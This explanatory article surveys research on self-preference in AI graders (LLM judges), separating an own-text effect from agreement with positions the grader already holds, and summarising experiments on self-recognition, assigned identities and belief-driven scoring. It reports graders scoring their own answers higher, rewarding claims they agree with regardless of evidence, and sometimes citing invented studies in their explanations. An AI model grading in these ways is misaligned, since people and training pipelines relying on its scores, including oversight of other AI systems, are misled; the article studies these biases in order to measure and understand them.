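# Self-preference and stance agreement in AI graders

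## How AI graders work and two ways they can be partial

An AI grader is a language model used to score an answer or pick the better of two. Research papers usually call it an LLM judge, where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the answers it grades also come from language models, and some were written by the same model under a different prompt. A grader may score its own answers too high. Researchers have reported this repeatedly since 2023 but disagree about why it happens.

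AI graders became common because human marking is slow and costly, and a simple program cannot mark an open-ended answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote a set of 80 two-part questions called MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time on the first part of each question, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

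*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks, reward models, self-refinement (a model criticises and rewrites its own draft) and the oversight of other AI systems among the uses of graders. People accept imperfect graders for benchmarks because few hospitals, for example, could spare enough doctors to do the same work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which made 4,960 rankings. In training, the grader scores a model's drafts, and the training procedure uses those scores as the reward, making the model more likely to write what scored well. The trained model can therefore pick up the grader's biases.

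Graders also review advice that has no answer key, such as business plans and research proposals. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, point out that much of the planning and argument people want from AI systems on AI risk lacks any practical feedback. Graders are weaker on this kind of work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for a human.

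### Scoring one answer and choosing between two

A scoring grader receives a question, one answer and some criteria. A typical prompt, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), tells the grader to rate the answer from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to reply with a single whole number and no explanation. A comparing grader receives two answers to the same question and replies A, B or tie.

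Researchers can often see the probability a grader gave its verdict as well as the verdict itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a grader that replies "A" may have given that reply a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used the probabilities of the two options to measure how strongly the grader preferred one over the other. For single scores on a five-point scale, they averaged the five possible ratings, each weighted by its probability.

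Scoring requires fewer judgments than comparing answers in pairs. Ten models need ten scores per question but 45 comparisons, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring also gives an absolute mark, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes as essential for tasks such as giving students feedback. But scores tend to cluster on a few values. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two graders judged descriptions of a lander's attempts to touch down, and the stronger one gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs from the same stage of training were tied. When the same grader compared attempts directly, only 2.7% of pairs were tied, and for both graders comparison tracked the true outcome better than scoring. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Justice or Prejudice?* that a grader without a reference answer has trouble scoring objectively because the surrounding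 context easily sways it.

When a grader compares two texts, its verdict can depend on their order. Panickssery and colleagues asked for each verdict twice, with the texts swapped, and GPT-4 changed its verdict in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in 89%. Most studies of favouritism therefore run every comparison in both orders. Some average the two results, while others count a changed verdict as a tie or discard it.

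The choice of format also affects how much favouritism a study finds. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but when it ranked the eight answers, it put its own 2.22 places higher than the other graders did. Raw scores mix favouritism with a grader's general strictness. A ranking removes the strictness because every grader has the same eight places to assign, so when the two disagree, the ranking is the better guide to whom a grader favours.

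### Two strategy memos

Suppose a company asks two language models to write a memo on whether to enter a new market. One recommends entry and the other recommends staying out. The company removes the names from the memos and asks the model that recommended entry which is better. It picks the memo for entry, which is its own.

The memo may be the better one, perhaps because it weighs the costs more carefully or deals with an objection that the other memo misses. In that case the verdict is right and the memo's authorship is a coincidence.

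The grader may instead recognise its own text. It can do so without a signature, because word choice, sentence length and layout all carry traces of the model that produced them. If recognition explained the choice, the grader would also have picked its own memo even if it had argued against entry.

A third possibility is that the grader already favours entry. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put seven common business tensions to several language models. The models mostly chose differentiation over commoditization and the long term over the short term, whatever the company's situation. A grader could have a similar standing preference for entry, in which case the rival's memo would have won if it had recommended entry.

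Finally, the grader may be unable to judge the question and so guess. Whether entry is profitable depends on what competitors and customers do, which neither memo's writer can foresee, and the TASTE result suggests that graders do little better than chance on some open questions like this. A guessing grader picks its own memo half the time, so one verdict cannot distinguish a guess from a settled preference. Many verdicts can also mislead. If a researcher looks only at cases where the grader's own answer was the worse one, a guessing grader will appear to favour itself in about half of them.

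These explanations can all apply to the same verdict. A grader might lean slightly towards entry, favour its own phrasing and have no confident answer to the business question.

### The terms

*Self-preference* is the observed tendency of a grader to favour its own answers, whatever the cause. The memo verdict is an example under any of the four explanations. "Self" here refers to text from the same underlying model, following Panickssery and colleagues, who use the word empirically and do not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

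The *own-text effect* is the part of a score due to the grader having written the text, with quality and position held fixed. To measure it in the example, one would compare the grader's scores for two equally good memos for entry, one its own and one from another model. The *stance agreement effect* is the part of a score due to the answer taking a position the grader holds, with quality and author held fixed. To measure this, one would compare the grader's scores for two equally good memos from the same author, one for entry and one against.

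*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others when no author is named. A model could have this ability and still grade fairly, so evidence of self-recognition is not enough to show that it affects the model's verdicts. A grader might also favor its own text without recognizing it, for example because it favors familiar phrasing. Panickssery and colleagues therefore define self-recognition and self-preference separately.

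*Harmful self-preference* means choosing one's own answer when the other answer is better by an outside standard. Chen and colleagues measure it on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where an answer key or a test suite supplies the standard. They take the questions on which the grader's own answer is wrong and the competitor's is right, and count how often the grader picks its own anyway:

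harmful self-preference rate = (own wrong answer chosen over a right one) ÷ (all cases with own answer wrong and the other right)

If a grader's own answer is wrong and its competitor's is right on 50 questions, and the grader picks its own on 30 of them, the rate is 60%. The rate measures how often the grader wrongly picks its own answer but not why, since recognising its own text and sticking to a mistaken belief would both raise it. Nobody can compute the rate for the memos, because the company will either enter the market or stay out, and it will never see the result of the other choice.

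### Why ordinary data confound the two effects

In an ordinary evaluation, several models answer a question and one of them grades the answers. The grader's own answer nearly always states the grader's own view, because the same training shapes what a model writes and what it later approves. However, a prompt may assign the model a side to argue, or a nearly undecided model may write in support of one view and later favour another. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, also caution that a model receives different prompts as author and as grader and doesn't behave exactly the same way in both roles. These exceptions are too rare and unsystematic to substitute for an experiment.

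The difficulty is easiest to see as a sum. Let the gap be the grader's rating of its own memo minus its rating of the rival's, and suppose for simplicity that the causes add up:

gap = Q + T + S + noise

The gap between the memos' scores is Q + T + S, where Q is the difference in quality, T is the own-text effect, and S is the stance agreement effect. The evaluation measures only this gap. Even if a panel of experts certified the memos as equally good, so that Q were zero, the evaluation would still give only the total of T and S, and any division of that total would fit. More questions of the same kind would reduce the noise but would not separate the two effects. If the effects interact (a grader might favor its own style only when it also agrees with the stance), the sum is too simple and the effects are even harder to separate.

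Two authors and two positions make four possible memos, but ordinary data contain only the grader's memo for entry and the rival's memo against it. A memo by the grader against entry, or one by the rival in favour, would break the link between author and position, and somebody has to produce it on purpose.

Better measures of self-preference do not remove the confound. Ansari and colleagues' main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the grader. It takes the average rank that the seven other models give an answer and subtracts the rank that the answer's own model gives it. Quality cancels out because all the models rank the same text. All eight models still ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. But the model that wrote an answer differs from the other seven in two ways. It produced the wording, and it also tends to share the clinical judgement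 that the wording expresses. Ansari and colleagues leave open whether shared style or a preference for certain kinds of evidence explains the result.

An answer key determines which answer is right, and so determines Q, but it does not separate the two kinds of partiality either. A grader that chooses its own wrong answer has chosen both a text it wrote and a claim it presumably accepts. Mahbub and Feng, who worked with multiple-choice questions about long passages, state outright that a grader can prefer an answer either because the style resembles its own or because the answer expresses an opinion it agrees with.

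### The first observation and the views that followed

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues calculated how often each of six models won its comparisons, first with human graders and then with AI graders. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues called this possible effect self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology that some papers still use for self-preference.

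They did not claim to have found a bias, because both graders also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, the data were few and the differences were small. They added that a controlled study would be hard because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. People who quote the 10% and 25% as measured bias leave out this caution, which was sound. The figures do not separate the effect of authorship from a general difference in taste between AI graders and humans, or from the effect of the grader agreeing with the answer.

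Later studies with more data leave little doubt that graders show self-preference, but researchers explain it in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that graders favour their own text partly because they recognise it. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports a different explanation, that graders reward positions they already hold, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the measured effect to grader error on hard questions, where a grader may choose another model's equally wrong answer almost as readily as its own. Mahbub and Feng hold that style and belief both contribute, and that shared belief becomes the main cause once differences in style are removed.

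## The view that graders favour text they recognise as their own

The view that graders favour text they recognise as their own depends on two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that graders can tell their own text from other text when the author isn't named. The second is that this ability leads them to score their own text higher.

### The summary experiments of 2024

The best-known case for this view is a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which tested models that are now several generations old. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two public collections. XSUM pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by humans, and CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 each summarised every article. The researchers standardised the punctuation and opening capitals in all the summaries and cut stock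 openings such as "Here are some highlights", so that formatting would not reveal the author.

Each model next saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a human. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and a separate prompt asked which it preferred. Both questions produced a score of the same form:

score = ½ × [P(own summary when shown first) + P(own summary when shown second)]

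The score, P, is the probability the model gave to its own summary when shown two. A score of 0.5 means the model could not recognise its own summaries, or did not prefer them. The researchers also showed the model one summary at a time, asked whether it had written that summary (yes or no), and asked it to rate the quality.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored close to 0.5 overall. All three models were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its own from any others. GPT-4 had by far the strongest preference for its own summaries on CNN/DailyMail, with a score of 0.91. When the models were shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 had any real ability to identify its own, and it still labelled most of them as not its own.

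Three models are too few to establish a relation, so Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples from 500 articles. Each example included the correct answer to the question "which summary did you write?", and the other 500 articles served as the test. The paper reports recognition accuracy above 90% for both models after this training, but the average scores it lists for Llama 2 are below 0.8 on both CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.90 on XSUM.

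Preference rose along with recognition. Across all the fine-tuned models the two scores fell roughly on a straight line, and the effect carried over from one collection of articles to the other. To check that fine-tuning as such had not produced the line, the researchers also trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fell on the same line. The scores for GPT-3.5, trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail, show the pattern:

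| Fine-tuning task | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognise own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the one with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Panickssery and colleagues read the control rows as support for their hypothesis, because whatever changed recognition also changed preference. But the same rows could reflect a habit learned in training. After GPT-3.5 was trained to pick the longer summary, it mostly chose the other summary over its own, at almost the same rate whether asked which was its own or which was better. This was presumably because its own summaries were usually shorter. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical, and each asks for a "1" or a "2", so the model may have kept picking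 the longer summary whatever the question was. A model trained to point to its own summary could likewise keep pointing to it when asked about quality. The straight line shows that the two answers move together, but not how much of this is favouritism and how much is habit.

Two further findings support this view a little. The researchers checked whether recognition training had made the models better writers, which would justify a stronger preference for their own work. They found a slight average preference for summaries written before the training over those written after it, so better writing does not explain the result. There was also a sign of the link before any fine-tuning. On XSUM, the more confidently GPT-3.5 identified a summary as its own, the more strongly it tended to prefer it.

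In the last experiment, which needed no training, Panickssery and colleagues put the author's name after each summary and then swapped the names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured the rival's summary when that summary carried GPT-4's name. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, however, GPT-4's preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's hardly changed on either collection. The XSUM result is good evidence that a belief about authorship can influence a verdict, but it does not show that graders form such a belief when the names are missing.

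The study also did not measure which summary was better, but Panickssery and colleagues offer an indirect argument. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. If both judged only quality, and in the same way, the two numbers would add up to 1. They add up to 1.3, so at least one model favours its own summaries. The real scores also summed to more than 1. But two graders with different tastes in summaries would produce the same excess without recognising their own text. To address this, a later re-test of the summary data used another model's answers of matching quality as stand-ins. Panickssery and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" for the causal hypothesis.

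### Why news summaries suit the view

One human summary in the XSUM collection reports that Lewis Hamilton took pole position at the Bahrain Grand Prix. A rival summary of the same article will report the same thing. A grader can hardly agree with one summary and disagree with the other, because both repeat what the article states without arguing for anything.

In the sum given earlier, using summaries brings the stance agreement effect S close to zero and leaves mainly the difference in quality Q and the own-text effect T. This makes news summaries one of the better kinds of text for testing for an own-text effect, and using them is a strength of the 2024 design. S may not vanish entirely, since a summariser has to decide which facts matter most and may later approve of the same selection. But that agreement is much weaker than the kind involved in comparing two strategy memos.

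Summaries contain no stance for a grader to agree with, so results from them can't show how large the own-text effect is relative to the effect of stance agreement. In a dispute over policy or business, the own-text effect could be small by comparison.

### A direction inside Llama 3

If graders recognise their own text, there should be some internal sign of it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for one in a small open model from Meta. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery of the summary study.) They compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant (post-training).

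The chat model was shown one text at a time, written either by itself or by a human, and asked whether it had written the text. It was right 57% to 66% of the time on three of four collections and did no better than chance on the fourth. The base model was at chance on all four.

To find what the chat model was using, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. They kept the cases in which the model had judged both its own text and a human's correctly, and took the difference:

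d = (average activations for own text) − (average activations for human text)

They scaled d to length one and removed the parts that merely tracked answer words such as "yes" or "me". The result is a direction in the space of activations, and one can add it to the model's activations a or take it out:

adding: a → a + c·d

removing: a → a − (a·d)d

Here c sets the strength. With a suitable strength in the middle layers, adding the direction made the model claim every test text as its own, including those written by humans, and subtracting it made the model deny every one. Removing the direction cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it did not change the model's answers on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so the direction does not just make the model agree. In another test, the researchers added the direction only to the words the model was reading, not to its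 answer, and could switch which of two texts the model claimed.

In the base model, the direction also responded more to the model's own text, but the response was unrelated to the answers. Post-training seems to have linked a stylistic signal to the claim "I wrote this". The texts that activated the direction most were cheery and conversational, much like the output that post-training rewards.

Familiarity does not explain these judgements well. Researchers usually measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. The correlation between perplexity and the model's choices never exceeded 0.16, and in most comparisons the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

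These experiments are strong evidence that a model can have an internal signal for its own authorship and use it, but weaker evidence that graders favour text they recognise as their own. Ackerman and Panickssery tested what the model claimed to have written, not how it scored text. Also, when a grader scores its own text against others, the others usually come from other chat models. Once all the texts were trimmed to equal length, the model could hardly tell its writing from that of other chat models, though it could still tell it from a human's.

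### Names and assigned identities

A grader that recognised its own text would still need a reason to score it higher. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) offers a possible reason, which is that models associate whatever they take to be themselves with good things. Its 72 experiments on eight models adapt a word-association task from psychology. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words such as "love", "peace", "hate" and "war", and writes one of the names after each word. If it pairs its own name with the pleasant words and the other name with the unpleasant ones, it shows a preference for itself.

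On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o favoured itself in this way for 98% of the words when the rival was Gemini and 90% when it was Claude. The preference disappeared in the programming interface for developers, where the figures were 53% and 51%. Lehr and colleagues traced the difference to a hidden instruction. The website appears to start each conversation by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, while the programming interface does not.

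When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o through the programming interface that it was ChatGPT, its preference for GPT over Gemini returned, at 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted in the same way, although its preference against GPT nearly disappeared rather than reversing. The effect also extended to "Kingo", a fictional model.

Preferences for the companies also followed the assigned identity. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when told it was ChatGPT and on 10% when told it was Gemini. The effect was weaker for chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman even when told it was ChatGPT, and the false Gemini identity widened the gap.

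Two controls test whether the model was only reacting to a name or playing a role. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT, which is evidence against the name alone causing the preference. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely weakened the preferences. This is weaker evidence against role-play, because a model can play the role of ChatGPT without being neutral.

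The bias also affected practical judgements. Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate job candidates who praised one model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the ratings significantly favoured the option that matched the identity the researchers had assigned to the model doing the rating. The differences were often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

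These experiments do not test whether graders recognise their own text, because the names were in plain view and the preference followed the assigned name rather than the model that was actually answering. They do give reason to expect that a grader would score an unsigned answer higher if it connected the answer with itself. Lehr and colleagues doubt the earlier work on text. They point out that a model may write in a certain style because it rates that style highly, in which case it would also rate its own answers highly without favouring itself.

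### Models that claim the best answer

The causation may also run the other way, with models claiming a text as their own because they like it. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) concluded this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* after testing ten models with a version of the security questions that banks use. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it identify itself. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each model had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company.

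Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition when they asked models to identify their own answers. Weaker models systematically claimed the answers of stronger ones, and the order of the models resembled that on public leaderboards. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

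Their explanation is that post-training teaches models to produce whatever people rate most highly, so models come to equate their own text with the best text. This is a serious problem for the recognition view, because if liking an answer leads a model to claim it, recognition and preference will rise and fall together even if recognition does not cause preference. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuned models wrote better summaries, but that does not rule out this possibility, because they did not test whether graders use quality as a clue to authorship.

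When models did recognise their own answers, they often had an obvious clue. Claude 3 Opus tended to open with a mild refusal, and Llama 3 70B with a compliment to the user. On answers of at most 100 words, Claude 3 Opus recognised itself 82% of the time when its answer had such a preamble and 62% when it had neither preamble nor refusal. The lower figure is still above chance, though it may partly reflect a preference for good answers.

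*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) repeated the challenge with ten later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The models then saw one text at a time and answered either "did you write this?" or "which of these ten models wrote this?"

When asked which model had written a text, the ten models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. Only four or five of them ever named themselves. For the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Several models associated good prose with these leading families in their written reasoning. Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference, and suggest that familiar style is a more likely cause.

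### The reply, and tests of newer models

Scoring below 90% on the yes-or-no task in *Know Thyself?* does not prove that a model cannot recognise its own text. Bai and colleagues used 90% as their baseline because a model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate. Average accuracy was 82% on short texts and 72% on long ones. But a model that said "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others would have some ability to tell them apart, and its accuracy would be only 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 69%. If own and other texts counted equally, it would score 65%, against a chance level of 50%. This does not explain the models' failure to name the right author.

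Models may also decline to claim text for reasons unrelated to their ability to recognise it. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

A model might treat its own text differently even when it denies having written it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five chat models their own and each other's answers and measured how widely each model spread its predictions for the next word. Every model predicted more confidently after its own text than after any other model's. The one base model tested this way showed no such difference. When a model explicitly reported that someone had inserted words into its answer, the report relied on a different internal process, which compared the words with what the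 model had been about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar check against earlier intentions as a basis for self-recognition. A grader reading an answer in a new conversation has no earlier intentions to check, so it can use only the text. Neither paper measured grades, and a model that predicts a text confidently does not necessarily give it a high score.

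*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, helps to explain why the earlier studies disagreed. It tested 21 models, the newest from 2025 (such as Claude Sonnet 4.5), on summaries, general conversation, safety questions and code. It varied whether a model saw one text or two, and whether the texts appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier replies. Models generally recognised their own text better when they saw two texts, and recognition differed widely between these subject areas. Panickssery and colleagues had relied mainly on pairs of short summaries, while Bai and colleagues had used single texts, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

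St. Amand and colleagues also confirmed that models tend to claim the better text. With two texts in view, differences between models in how often they claimed their own text went closely with differences in how often they preferred it. To see whether anything remained beyond this, they used ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, and fitted a line:

accuracy = α + β × (grader's rating − rival's rating)

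The slope β measures how much easier recognition becomes against weaker rivals. The constant α is the accuracy the line predicts when a grader and its rival have equal ratings, where preferring the better text should no longer help. In the format closest to ordinary grading, with two texts inside the user's message, α exceeded 0.5 for 21 of 23 graders, counting a model with and without written reasoning as two. For 17 of them, the whole margin of error was above 0.5. The average α was 0.60, ranging from 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 0.78 for Qwen 3.0 80B. With single texts, the average fell to 0.54.

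This is the best evidence so far against the claim that self-recognition is only a preference for good answers. Most of these models can recognise their own text to some degree, but many only slightly. However, a leaderboard rating measures a model's overall performance, and two models with equal ratings may still differ on a given question. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for the length or correctness of individual answers, and length was the clue that had inflated Llama 3's results.

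To test whether recognition changes grades, the researchers trained three small models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions. After training on pairs of conversational answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven versions of the training.

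In the most telling experiment, models were trained to identify another model's answers as their own. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.33 places higher. Better recognition of style alone would not explain why each model came to favour the answers it had learned to claim.

The habit that may explain the 2024 fine-tuning results is a less likely explanation here, because ranking many answers is a different task from choosing between two. It is still possible, since the shift was largest when the training most resembled the grading, which would be expected if the models had partly learned to pick out a certain kind of text whatever the question. Even if recognition causes the entire effect, the result shows only what trained recognition can do to a small model's grades, not how much of an untrained grader's self-preference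 comes from the weaker recognition that most models have.

It is also unclear whether models recognise their own text specifically. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama 3.1 70B who had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model put the probability that it was the author at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for those by humans, but it gave a base model's summaries about the same probability as its own. For summaries it had written in the voice of a pirate, the probability was only 0.05, compared with 0.89 for those in the voice of a librarian. It also denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it found them highly predictable, so familiarity alone does not explain its answers. The model seems to recognise the style of a helpful assistant more than its own authorship. A grader that rewards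 this style would favour its own answers over a human's, but it would give much of the same advantage to any other model that writes like an assistant.

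## The view that graders favour positions they already hold

A grader might also score its own answers highly because they take positions it already holds, like the model in the memo example with a standing preference for entry. To test this, researchers leave the grader's own writing out of the comparison and change only the position, either keeping the author the same on both sides or using sentences too short to carry an author's style. If the score still changes, the own-text effect cannot be the reason. Researchers infer the link to self-preference from these experiments, because a model's answers usually state its own views.

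Researchers say a model holds a position, or believes a claim, if it gives the same answer when they repeat and reword the question. Describing a model this way implies nothing about what goes on inside it.

### One word changed

The largest of these experiments is by Zahraei and colleagues, who collected 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims. Of the claims, 473 were matters of opinion, 442 were misinformation and 348 were harmful, such as stereotypes. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were, from 1 to 7.

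The simplest test uses claims without arguments. Neither "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" nor "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" gives the reader a reason to accept it. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, but an AI grader gave the first a 1 and the second a 6. The grader justified the 6 by pointing to the sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence cites no evidence.

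Zahraei and colleagues measured the effect as a gap:

Δ = (average score of the negated claims) − (average score of the original claims)

For misinformation and harmful claims, a model's training favours the negation, so a positive gap means extra points for agreement. The gap was positive for every model and every prompt. On harmful claims it was 0.78 points for Qwen3 4B, 1.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. DeepSeek v3.2 is far larger than these small models but still had a gap of 2.51. The largest gap, on misinformation, was 3.4 points, or 57% of the scoring range.

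Authorship can hardly explain these gaps. The two claims in a pair differ by about a word, so any trace of an author is present in both, and 15 models cannot all have written the same sentence. The comparisons that involve longer arguments are weaker evidence, because the two texts also differ in style and may differ in author. In those comparisons, a bare claim that a model agreed with scored 6 or 7, while a well-crafted argument for the opposite side scored 1 or 2, even though length and structure should have helped the longer text.

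Changing the prompt did not help much. Zahraei and colleagues tried four wordings, including one that told the grader to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation, and an explicit instruction to be independent widened it in 35% to 43% of conditions.

The researchers also read the explanations that eight models wrote for bare claims they had scored 5 or higher. In 1% of these cases the model invented a specific study or institution, and in 11% it referred vaguely to experts or consensus. In the other 88% it wrote that evidence was missing but still gave the high score. One model gave a 6 to the sentence "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act", describing it as a generally accepted truth but also writing that it had no support. However, a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its score, so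 the 88% is a better measure of what the explanations contain than of why the scores were high.

The human scores of 1 make people look more impartial than they are. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) asked 840 British adults to rate identical arguments about immigration. Participants found the arguments that matched their own attitude towards immigrants stronger. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three further experiments in which prior beliefs influenced people's judgements of political arguments more than the arguments' quality did. Human ratings are therefore a doubtful benchmark for grading an essay on asylum policy, though they are safe for a bare claim about bleach.

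### Essays, debates and fact-checks

Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven of the models three tasks that are more common than scoring the persuasiveness of a single sentence. They used 200 claims, half misinformation and half harmful stereotypes. In the fact-checking task, the grader received an authoritative document that supported the claim. In the essay task, it scored well-written essays with the same structure but opposite conclusions. In the debate task, two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, one for the true side and one for the false side, and the researchers swapped the speeches to remove any effect of order.

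| Grader | Document overruled (misinformation) | Points a good essay lost for its conclusion (harmful claims) | Points the true side gained in debate (harmful claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 19% | 0.76 | 0.36 |

All the effects run in the same direction, but a grader that looks fair on one task may be partial on another. Llama 3.1 8B overruled the document almost every time but deducted only a quarter of a point from the essays. GPT-4o-mini followed the document more than half the time but deducted nearly three points.

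Asking the graders to write out their reasoning did not reliably remove the effect, which grew in 40% of conditions. In the debate task, OLMo 3's preference for the true side rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and its reasoning was mostly about which side had the facts right instead of how the speeches were built.

The preference appears to grow during post-training. Tulu 3 is an open model with a released version from each of its three post-training stages. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second trains it on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and the third trains it on tasks that a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). With the first prompt, the gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after the first stage, 3.29 after the second and 3.14 after the third. On harmful claims, it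 was 1.97, 2.44 and 2.38.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training data, rather than the training method, are the root cause of the gap, because it is present at all three stages. But in their figures the gap jumped at the second stage, when both the data and the method changed, so either could be responsible.

### Whether this is bias or accuracy

The main objection to these experiments is that a grader marking down a false claim, such as that bleach cures COVID-19, is simply being accurate.

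The objection is partly right. A false claim does not persuade an informed reader, so a 1 for the bleach cure is correct however the question is read. The 6 for its negation is harder to defend, because a bare sentence gives readers no reason to change their minds. In many grading tasks, though, truth is part of quality. If the criteria include accuracy, the points an essay loses for a false conclusion belong to Q in the earlier sum, not S. They are a stance agreement effect when the criteria leave truth out, as in a prompt to judge only rhetoric.

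A grader with no views would also be easy to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models as decision-makers on hard legal questions, says that a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments, but not so open that it becomes impressionable.

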